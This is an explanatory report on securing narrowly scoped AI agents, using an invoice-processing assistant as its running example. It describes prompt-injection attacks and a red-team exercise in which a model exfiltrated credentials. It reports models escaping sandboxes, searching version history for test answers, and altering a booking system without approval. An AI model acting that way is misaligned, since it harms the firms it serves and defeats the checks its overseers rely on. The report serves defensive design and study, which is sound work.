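# When sandboxed, narrowly scoped AI assistants can be trusted with real work: the evidence on security and resilience

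## What a delegated assistant is, and what "secure and resilient" means

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model inside software that lets it act through tools on someone's behalf, over several steps. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it can open files, look up customers and write emails, and firms have begun to give such systems routine office work as well as programming. These abilities also make the assistant useful to attackers, because anyone who can get text in front of the model may be able to steer it. The assistant can also go wrong without an attacker. Developers and their customers therefore limit what the assistant is allowed to do and what it can access, but it is hard to know whether those limits hold.

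*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a consultation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a system into at least one generative model and the "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. It covers only systems whose actions cause lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes programs that only retrieve documents and answer from them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives almost the same description. "Super intelligence" (SI) in that title means AI, regardless of how capable a given system is. US agencies adopted the term in autumn 2026, and NIST's centre for testing AI systems changed its name from CAISI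 to CAISSI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, defines SI as the technologies formerly called AI, together with their promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities" (OCC, 2026).

### An assistant in a shared mailbox

Suppose a wholesaler with fifteen staff keeps one shared mailbox for invoices, orders and complaints. An AI assistant reads the mailbox, looks up supplier records and drafts payments, which a bookkeeper then approves or rejects in the banking software. Similar products already exist. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes one that monitors an inbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches each invoice to a vendor and creates draft purchase documents for a person to review.

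When an invoice arrives, the assistant works in a loop. The software sends the model one long text, called the context, which contains the firm's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task. The model returns a tool call, a structured request such as "open the newest message". Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the request, adds the message and its attachment to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the whole text. The model then returns a tool call for the supplier's record, which the software also adds. After that, it returns another to write the draft payment. The loop ends when the model returns a plain answer instead of a tool call, such as a note to the bookkeeper that one draft is waiting.

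The assistant's scope, meaning the tasks, data and actions that the firm has given it, is small:

| Part of the scope | Who else can write to it | What a misdirected assistant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox: messages, attachments, old threads | Anyone who knows the address; all staff | Pass on prices, customers' details or staff correspondence |
| Supplier records: names, bank accounts, payment terms | Staff, often at a supplier's request | Reveal account details; match an invoice to the wrong supplier |
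| Payment drafts: payee, amount, date, reference line | The bookkeeper | Propose a wrong account, a wrong amount, or the same invoice twice |

The assistant has no web access and no tool for sending mail, releasing a payment or editing a supplier's record. It can still send information out of the firm in a payment's reference line, which the payee receives once the bookkeeper approves the draft.

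Most of what the assistant reads is untrusted content, meaning text or files that someone other than the user or operator could have written. Plausible attackers include a stranger who has the assistant's address, a real supplier trying to get paid twice, a criminal who has taken over a supplier's email account and writes within a genuine thread, an employee, and a company that provides one of the assistant's tools. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after the customer has approved it.

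Microsoft recommends that customers keep the agent's mailbox hidden from vendors, so that employees see each invoice first and can spot a fraud. This keeps strangers from emailing the agent directly, but it protects less against a convincing invoice, because an employee who forwards the file also forwards any text in it that a person would not notice.

### Instructions planted in content

The model receives the firm's instructions, the supplier's record and a stranger's email in one stream of text. The software marks where each piece begins and ends, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a sentence in an email. But the marks are also just text, the training doesn't guarantee that the model will favor the operator's instructions, and no program outside the model enforces the distinction between sources.

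In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions that the model follows against its operator's intent. The injection is direct if the instructions are in the prompt itself, and indirect if they are in content that the assistant reads, such as an invoice. NIST's researchers also use the word hijacking, which FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* describes as an attack in which the agent takes in data containing malicious instructions.

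Vetting the tools is not enough, because a safe tool can still deliver malicious content. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, that passes every malware check but loads a project's introductory file containing an attacker's instructions directly into the context. Likewise, the wholesaler's email software can work flawlessly and still deliver a malicious email.

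In a direct injection, an attacker gets a user to give the assistant malicious instructions. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prepared prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read a file of login credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect. At the wholesaler, a caller could do the same by persuading the bookkeeper to paste a "new invoice template" into the assistant. The exercise tested one prompt against one product, so 24 out of 25 is not a general rate, but it shows that an attacker's instructions can reach an assistant with the user's authority.

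### Limits on behaviour and limits on reach

A guardrail is a probabilistic defence in or around the model: training, marking untrusted text, or a classifier that checks inputs or actions. According to Anthropic, the shared weakness of these defences is that they affect what the agent tends to do but not what it is able to do.

A permission is a rule about which tool calls go through and under what conditions, and software outside the model enforces it. The wholesaler's assistant may read any message without asking, but the bookkeeper must approve its payment drafts. It cannot release a payment because the firm never gave it a tool for that. These limits follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. NIST, NSA and CISA put this principle first in their list of technical controls.

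A sandbox, also enforced by software outside the model, limits which files, networks and processes the assistant can reach. Egress control is the part that limits where data can go from there. A sandbox works even when nobody knows why the assistant misbehaved. As Anthropic notes, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a workaround the model finds. But a sandbox does not prevent misuse of the access that the job requires. The mailbox assistant has to be able to draft payments, so even the best sandbox would let it draft one to the wrong account.

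What remains is the blast radius: the most damage the assistant could do with the access it has, if it were wholly misdirected. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Write *p* for the chance of a harmful failure in a given month and *B* for the blast radius over that month. No loss can exceed *B*, so

expected monthly loss ≤ *p* × *B*.

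Guardrails lower *p*, while permissions and sandboxes mostly lower *B*. An engineer can work out *B* from the configuration, assuming the enforcing software has no holes, but has to estimate *p* because it depends on who attacks and how hard they try. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage has grown with the models' capabilities and access.

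Suppose the banking software rejects any payment draft above $2,000 and any that would bring the month's total above $20,000. The firm can then lose at most $20,000 a month in payments, even if the bookkeeper approves every draft. The cap doesn't protect confidentiality, so the whole mailbox could still be exposed.

### Where failures start

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by source: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack.

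User misuse includes both deliberate harm and carelessness, such as asking the assistant to get around a check the user finds annoying. The wholesaler's bookkeeper might tell the assistant to split a $3,500 invoice into two drafts so that each fits under the cap.

Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. According to Anthropic, weaker models more often misread a situation, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are more likely to reach a goal in a way nobody foresaw, bypassing limits that nobody had spelled out. Its staff have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, relayed an ABC News report about an assistant that altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the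 rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. One news story can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an assistant can cause harm without an attacker if the system it is using accepts the change.

External attack includes prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model. The categories overlap slightly. In the exercise with the prepared prompt, for example, an outsider's instruction reached the model through a user who was at most careless.

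Other bodies classify the risks differently. NIST's consultation distinguishes between adversarial attacks during training or use, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models that still behave harmfully. It does not list careless users. NIST, NSA and CISA classify incidents by whether anyone instructed the action. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits, and give unauthorised financial transactions as a possible example. They count actions resulting from prompt injection as instructed, because the attacker instructed them. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets an information system.

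Suppose the mailbox assistant splits an invoice to get it under the cap. That is an attack if an email told it to, a control incident if it did so unprompted to clear a backlog, and misuse if the bookkeeper asked. The two resulting drafts look the same in every case, but the remedies differ, and so does the evidence. A year without errors on honest invoices is very weak evidence that the assistant can resist a determined fraudster, and a good result against simulated fraudsters is weak evidence that it can handle a supplier who changes the invoice layout. NIST seems to be moving toward a similar distinction in incident response. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a separate part of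 its guidance for each.

### Secure and resilient

The usual definitions come from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines a system as secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can get it, integrity means that nobody improperly alters data or actions, and availability means that the system works when people need it. A system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment or use, or if it can keep functioning and, where necessary, degrade "safely and gracefully". NIST also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal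 function after an unexpected adverse event.

NIST calls security and resilience distinct but also says that security includes resilience, although many adverse events, such as a power cut or a new invoice format, involve no attacker. Prompt injection fits the definitions even less neatly. The assistant opens a mailbox, reads a record and writes a draft, all within its authorised access, but it does so for the attacker's purpose. The definition of security therefore covers prompt injection mainly through the words "and use". Accuracy is separate from both security and resilience. NIST lists validity and reliability as their own characteristic, the base for the rest, and observes that an inaccurate but secure system is undesirable.

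NIST is revising the framework, and no new text had appeared by early December 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes on the framework's own page. None of those subjects touches the two definitions, though the revision may go further than that list. Separately, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. For the moment the 2023 wording stands, and for the wholesaler it comes down to five questions:

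1. Can an outsider make the assistant leak?
2. Can an outsider make it act wrongly?
3. Can an outsider stop it working?
4. When it fails, does it fail into a harmless state?
5. Can the firm notice the damage and undo it?

To answer the question about leaks, the firm has to list every place where an outsider can read the assistant's output, including the reference line. The wrong action that matters most is a draft with a fraudster's account number on it. A flood of messages can stop the work, but an overcautious defence has the same effect. For example, a classifier that quarantines every invoice containing an odd sentence protects the payments but leaves suppliers unpaid. Researchers therefore measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant completes with a defence switched on.

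At the wholesaler, a failure is harmless if the assistant produces no draft and leaves the message where the bookkeeper will see it. A harmful failure is easy to build in by accident. For example, if the assistant takes the account number from the invoice when the supplier database is down, it keeps working but pays whoever wrote the invoice. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes a sensible default for a related case, which is to keep a newly created vendor blocked until a responsible person unblocks it.

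A compromised agent can be hard to notice. Anthropic warns that after an injected instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised a similar concern, that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. MeriTalk reports that they also worried agents may fail faster than people can respond. Whether the damage can be undone depends on what kind it is. The bookkeeper can delete a draft in a second, a released payment may or may not come back, and nobody can recall a leaked customer list. OCC adds the requirement that critical business continue in the meantime, which small firms tend to forget, so somebody at the wholesaler still has to know how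 to pay a supplier by hand.

### What "trusted" has to name

A claim that an assistant is secure or can be trusted has to name the task, or it is too vague to test. NIST ties trustworthiness to the context of use and, following an international standard, defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use". According to the OCC, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The wholesaler's assistant falls between those two, and would be much closer to the first if the bookkeeper began approving drafts without reading them.

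The claim must also specify the attacker, because the same defence performs differently against different ones. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly 0.1% on single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. The 0.1% figure therefore applies to someone who sends one bad invoice, but not to someone who sends a hundred and learns from each.

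The third element is a tolerable loss, which the firm must choose rather than measure. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Suppose the firm will accept an expected loss of $500 a month on payments, with the cap of $20,000 in place. Then *p* must stay below 500 / 20,000, or 2.5% a month. If ten hostile messages arrive each month, and each independently has a probability *q* of succeeding and getting past the bookkeeper, then 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰ must be at most 0.025. This limits *q* to about 0.25% per message. With a hundred hostile messages, the limit falls to about 0.025%. A firm that a single $20,000 loss would bankrupt should not judge its risk by the average, and should lower the cap before trying to reduce *q*.

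A usable claim for the wholesaler might therefore be that the assistant can draft payments of up to $2,000 to suppliers already on file, with an expected loss below $500 a month and no customer data leaving the firm, even if strangers and hijacked supplier accounts send up to ten hostile messages a month. The claim no longer holds if the firm adds a tool for answering emails, because the assistant could then leak data in a new way. It also no longer holds for a new model version, because *q* applied to the old one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by six agencies from five countries, accordingly asks organisations for ongoing visibility and assurance. It also suggests that they consider alternatives that may carry less risk for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes altogether. A fixed matching rule may be enough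 for a firm with thirty invoices a month, all in the same format.

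## Theoretical arguments about whether injected instructions can be ruled out

The wholesaler's claim depended on *q*, the chance that a single hostile message succeeds. If someone could prove that *q* is zero, the wholesaler would not have to estimate it. Engineers have something close to such a proof for SQL injection, an older attack, but not for prompt injection.

### Why databases have a fix and models do not

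SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a web shop builds its queries by pasting customers' search text into SQL, a customer can type SQL that turns a product search into a command to change or copy the database. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the database a command with an empty slot and passing the customer's text separately as the slot's value. The database then never runs any of that text as a command.

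Security engineers often assume that prompt injection can be fixed in much the same way as SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls this comparison dangerous. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Guardrails try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

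Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, try to turn this into a theorem. Their argument has four premises:

1. The model processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and "pay" gets the same vector in the firm's instructions as in a stranger's email.
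2. Nothing in the model enforces a record of where text came from. An attacker can imitate the marks between passages, and a token's position shows only where it stands.
3. The same computation chooses the actions. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the whole context into the state that determines the next tool call, so the stranger's email contributes to that choice.
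4. An attacker can encode the same content in unlimited ways, while training covers a finite number of them.

Some researchers conclude that nothing inside the model can guarantee "semantic-faithful control", where the model's decisions about tools depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded.

Part of the proof concerns how well an ideal observer could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal vectors. If both kinds are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

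*P* = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds produce vectors with identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.98, the best observer is wrong 1% of the time.

The first three premises describe ordinary language models fairly, but the argument supports a weaker conclusion than "impossible." Single tokens clearly overlap, since both kinds of text use the same words. But the model acts on later internal states, which also reflect position and surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too. They base this assumption on experiments in which other researchers found strings of meaningless characters that switch models from refusing a request to complying. The fourth premise is similarly limited, because it shows that training can't certify a model against every encoding, not that every model is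 vulnerable.

The theorem also covers only the model itself. Pant and colleagues exclude systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block untrusted text from reaching the computations that control actions, or leave authorisation to outside software. The wholesaler's payment cap is an example of outside authorisation, and designs such as CaMeL apply outside enforcement to much more of the assistant's work.

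*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a second impossibility proof, for wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. The proof assumes that the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts have similar rewrites. If a series of safe prompts comes ever closer to the boundary of what is unsafe, the wrapper leaves each one unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the boundary prompt unchanged. If the danger also rises faster beyond the boundary than the wrapper can reduce it, a region of unsafe prompts gets through. The proof doesn't cover systems that may reject a message, so the wholesaler can avoid this limit by quarantining suspicious invoices, though some honest suppliers would be paid late.

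### Attacks that contain no instruction

An email from a supplier might say that its bank account is frozen for an audit and that the bookkeeper agreed this morning to pay the March invoice into another account. The email contains no command to the assistant, so a filter that perfectly separated instructions from data would still let it through. The assistant should draft a payment to the new account if the email is true, but the same draft would pay a fraudster if it is false.

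Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that cases like this are the real difficulty. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy consists in information flowing according to the norms of its context. A patient's test result may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer, although the content is identical. Each norm has five parameters, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from disclosing information to taking actions:

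| Parameter | In the email about the frozen account |
|---|---|
| Sender: who makes the request | The supplier, or someone using its name |
| Receiver: who gets the result | The holder of the new account |
| Subject: whose data or interests are at stake | The wholesaler and the real supplier |
| Information type: what data or action the request concerns | A payment draft with a new account number |
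| Transmission principle: on what authority | The bookkeeper's agreement |

In this framework, an attacker supplies a false parameter value that would make the action appropriate if it were true. The attacker may forge the sender's identity or invent the agreement. Even when the assistant identifies all five parameters correctly, an attacker can manipulate its judgement of what is legitimate, for example by claiming that an important customer will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today.

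Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether such attacks can be detected from the text of an email by building 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said only that a reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers deliberately left out the crude phrases that such classifiers learn to detect, so the result doesn't rule out a better classifier. But no classifier can determine from the email alone what the user has authorised.

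The impossibility argument follows from two situations that look the same. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has produced the same appearance. The assistant has checked everything it can check, and what it observes is identical in both. Let *p* be the probability that it acts on that observation. Then

P(acts on the fraud) + P(refuses the honest request) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

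So at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. An assistant that always responds the same way to the same observation gets one of the two situations wrong every time.

The proof is short because it assumes the hard part, that such a pair exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown this for every deployment, and that more verification can remove the pair. For example, the bookkeeper can tell the honest case from the fraudulent one by calling the supplier on the number already on file. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is plausible, but it is a forecast, and the "always" in their title depends on it. The theorem also takes the norm as given, so it doesn't establish whether a verbal agreement should have been enough.

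It also doesn't account for the relative cost of the two errors. Suppose the wholesaler gets 100 such emails, one of them forged, and a wrong payment costs $2,000 while a call costs $10 in staff time. Acting on every email costs $2,000. Calling about every email costs $1,000 and, if the calls are reliable, leads to the right decision on all of them.

The assistant also can't ignore what emails claim, because it has to take the amount and the due date from the invoice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers and found that most benchmarks use tasks fully specified by the user's prompt. On such benchmarks, defences that keep what the assistant reads from influencing what it does look better than they are.

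### Defining an attack by its context

The same dependence on context runs through Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They first define an execution context, which consists of the user's request, the steps so far, the assistant's memory, the state of the systems around it, the sources that have authenticated themselves, and a map of who may access what. An action is secure in that context if it has four properties:

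| Property | Requirement | A breach at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The request is permissible and the steps so far serve it | Asked to process invoices, the assistant starts comparing suppliers' prices |
| Action alignment | This particular step serves the request | It opens a customer's complaint while drafting a payment |
| Source authorisation | The instructions it follows come from authenticated sources | It obeys a stranger's email |
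| Data isolation | Information goes only where the permissions allow | It writes a customer's address in the reference line |

Checking these properties would require what Siu and colleagues call oracle functions. One would identify the input that caused an action, another would trace that input to its source, and others would judge whether the action serves the task. Nobody can build these functions perfectly, but they serve as a specification, and real defences approximate one or more of them. Identifying which input caused an action is an unsolved research problem.

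Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an action that is caused by an unauthenticated source and doesn't serve the user's task. Under this definition, an email that gets the assistant to leak customer data is an attack, but an invoice that asks for payment within 30 days doesn't count as one, although it contains an outside instruction. Older definitions that look only for instructions in data would flag both.

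But the formula has a gap where the wholesaler is most exposed. In one of the paper's examples, a recipe website tells a shopping assistant which payment method to use. Siu and colleagues count this as a breach of source authorisation, even though the purchase serves the user's task. Yet their combined formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, and a separate condition already requires every action to do so. The source condition therefore excludes nothing more, and the recipe website's instruction passes. A forged invoice raises the same problem, since the firm asked the assistant to pay invoices. Whether this draft serves the task depends on whether the invoice is genuine, and the two situations look the same.

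Siu and colleagues derived their four properties from 87 papers and don't claim that the list is complete. The properties leave out attacks on availability, such as flooding the mailbox, but they do cover attacks that take effect later. For example, if the assistant keeps notes, a false statement it saves from an email today can corrupt a payment next month.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. A warehouse worker who isn't allowed to create payment drafts might email the shared mailbox and ask for one. The assistant is allowed to create drafts, so it creates one. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for cases like this one, where the user is authenticated but lacks permission for what the assistant does. David C also uses it when a stranger sends a malicious email.

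In conventional software, the usual fix for a confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its permissions) is to make it check the requester's permissions instead of its own, which requires knowing who the requester is. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone has authorised. But once the context mixes the firm's instructions with a dozen emails, there may be no single requester to check. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends that developers use ordinary software to limit the damage.

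He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would make the wholesaler's mailbox assistant useless, because strangers aren't allowed to draft payments there. The firm can keep the assistant only by treating each draft as a stranger's proposal, which leaves the real authority over payments with the bookkeeper.

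### Two rules of thumb

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. Such an assistant can read a secret, receive an instruction to steal it and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions completely. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, and says vendors usually fixed them by closing the channel for sending data out. He has little faith in filters said to catch 95% of attacks. With ten independent hostile messages a month, as in the wholesaler's claim, such a filter would let at least one through in about 40% of months.

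The mailbox assistant has all three, because the reference line counts as an outward channel. But the rule doesn't account for how much information a channel can carry. If the banking software accepts only an eight-digit invoice number in that line, a thief might get out part of an account number but not a customer list.

The trifecta is too lax about any harm other than data theft. Even if the assistant has no outward channel, a planted instruction could still make it propose a wrong account or lose a complaint. Willison acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he welcomed a broader rule from Meta.

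Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check. The mailbox assistant has all three because it reads strangers' emails, has access to supplier records and creates drafts. The bookkeeper's approval provides the required supervision.

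The Rule of Two can be too strict because it ignores the size of a change. Suppose the assistant also sorts messages into folders for orders, invoices and complaints. Moving a message changes state, so someone would have to approve every move, which would take about as long as sorting the mail by hand. A firm that can undo a wrong move in seconds could reasonably make an exception.

Meta's rule can also be too lax. Meta expects no meaningful harm from an injection if the agent has no access to sensitive data or systems, the combination of A and C. Willison later objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do damage without any private data. For example, an assistant that deletes spam from a public order form may have no private data, but a competitor could submit a message that gets it to delete genuine orders. Counting the order form as a sensitive system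 would answer the objection, but then nearly everything a business would want an assistant to change is sensitive, and the combination of A and C hardly ever occurs.

Even an assistant that can't change anything may mislead the person who reads its answers. If it tells the bookkeeper that a colleague has confirmed the new account by phone, the bookkeeper may enter the payment themselves. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, but cautions that users may confirm a warning without reading it. These are serious gaps for a firm that relies mainly on one person's approval. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other ordinary precautions.

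### People fall for fraud too

Firms accept that a forged email will sometimes fool their bookkeeper, and they limit the losses with payment caps, call-backs and second signatures. By the same reasoning, an assistant that imperfectly separates instructions from data is good enough if attackers succeed rarely and gain little. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem supports this reply because it isn't specific to language models, and a bookkeeper who sees only the email faces the same two errors. David C likewise accepts that some risk will remain, and advises against using a language model in systems that can't tolerate that risk.

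The reply is a good answer to the demand for a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the assistant is as hard to fool as the bookkeeper. A string of meaningless characters won't persuade a person to release a payment. A bookkeeper can also remember last year's dispute with a supplier or ask a colleague, while the assistant has only the checks that someone has built for it.

The assistant's mistakes are also easier to reproduce. Thousands of firms may use the same model, so an attacker can test emails on a copy and send one that works to all of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails they had developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on other models, where they worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. Testing on the firm's own system is riskier for the attacker, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls to catch it early.

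Theory can show that the model alone can't give the wholesaler a general guarantee, but it can't supply a value for *q*. Pant and colleagues' formula rules out perfect recognition whether the unavoidable error is one in ten or one in a million. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, ordinary deceptive emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). The figure rose to 96.7% when an attacking model knew the assistant's instructions and could revise its emails over many attempts. Those instructions told the assistant to send mail without asking whenever it judged this appropriate, so a more cautious set-up might have done better. The wholesaler needed *q* to stay below about 0.25%. Even for the ordinary emails, one success in 150 is compatible with a true rate well below or well above that limit.

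## Designs that give guarantees by construction

Developers cannot guarantee that a language model will ignore a planted instruction, but they can build the assistant so that the model reading a stranger's email cannot affect which tools run. Even an attacker who completely fools that model then cannot trigger any extra tool calls. The attacker can still influence the values that the assistant takes from the email, such as an amount or a name, and these designs differ mainly in how they treat those values.

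### Two models with separate jobs

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes values between them.

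At the wholesaler, the bookkeeper asks for a draft payment for the newest invoice. The privileged model instructs the orchestrator to open the message and have the quarantined model find the amount. The orchestrator stores the result under a name such as AMOUNT and returns only confirmation that AMOUNT exists. The privileged model then requests a draft for AMOUNT, and the orchestrator fills in the figure when it makes the tool call. If the invoice also contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tools to do so, and the privileged model never receives that text.

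This protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. If the privileged model's plan uses the account number printed on an invoice, a fraudster's number on that invoice goes into the payment even though both models follow their rules.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, closes much of that gap. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, who built an extension to it, describe how it works:

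1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python that leaves out constructs such as open-ended loops. It writes this plan before the assistant opens any untrusted content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model like a function and gets back structured data, such as an email address.
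3. The interpreter labels every value with the sources it came from and the people who may read it. CaMeL's term for these labels is capabilities.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a small function in ordinary code that allows or denies the call and states a reason.

A plan for the wholesaler might look like this, with `extract` standing for the call to the quarantined model:

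```
message  = open_newest_message()
invoice  = extract(message, "supplier, amount, due date, note")
supplier = find_supplier(invoice.supplier)
draft_payment(account = supplier.account,
              amount  = invoice.amount,
              date    = invoice.due_date,
              note    = invoice.note)
```

The firm's policy for `draft_payment` could require the account number to come from a supplier record, while allowing the amount, date and note to come from an email. Suppose an invoice announces a change of bank and gives a new account number. The plan never takes an account number from the message, so the announcement can at most end up in the note. The policy also protects the firm against its own assistant's planning mistakes. If the privileged model had written a plan that took the number from the invoice, the interpreter would have reached the last line, found an email among the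 sources of `account`, and refused the call.

Security engineers use the term control-flow integrity for the property behind this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents as the requirement that which tools an agent calls, and in what order, stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

### What an email can still do

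Suppose the wholesaler owes a supplier $190, but the invoice lists $1,900. The plan is correct, the account is the supplier's own, and the policy allows the amount to come from the email, so the assistant drafts a payment for ten times the debt. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids a money transfer if untrusted data has influenced either the recipient or the amount. The wholesaler can't adopt that rule because it gets the amount from the invoice. It can instead compare the amount with a purchase order that its own staff entered, or leave the bookkeeper to check it.

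The email also supplies the supplier's name, so its sender can direct a payment to any supplier on file. This would help a dishonest supplier but not a stranger. If the plan contains a choice, such as drafting a payment if the message is an invoice and filing it otherwise, the message can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one.

The note can also mislead the bookkeeper who reads it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's stated goals exclude stopping attacks that work only through misleading text.

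CaMeL also treats the user's prompt as trusted, so in a case like Anthropic's exercise with the prepared prompt, the policy would be the only protection for the credentials file against the instruction.

Some useful tasks don't fit the design. If the bookkeeper says "do whatever the supplier asks for in this message", nobody can write the plan before reading the message. Systems usually handle this by asking the user to endorse each such action, but attackers can then try to deceive the user, who also grows tired of the requests. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

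The wholesaler now needs a separate probability for each kind of harm instead of the single *q*. The chance that an email diverts money to an account not on file is zero if the software works, the policy is right and the bookkeeper doesn't change the draft. The wholesaler still has to measure the chance that an email inflates an amount, and the cap of $2,000 per draft still limits that amount.

### Information-flow control

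CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s for tracking where data came from and where it may go. Give each value *x* two labels. Let *u*(*x*) be 1 if an untrusted source influenced it and 0 if not, and let *s*(*x*) be 1 if it contains private data and 0 if not. A value computed from others takes the worst label among them:

*u*(*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)) = max(*u*(*x*₁), …, *u*(*x*ₙ)), and likewise for *s*.

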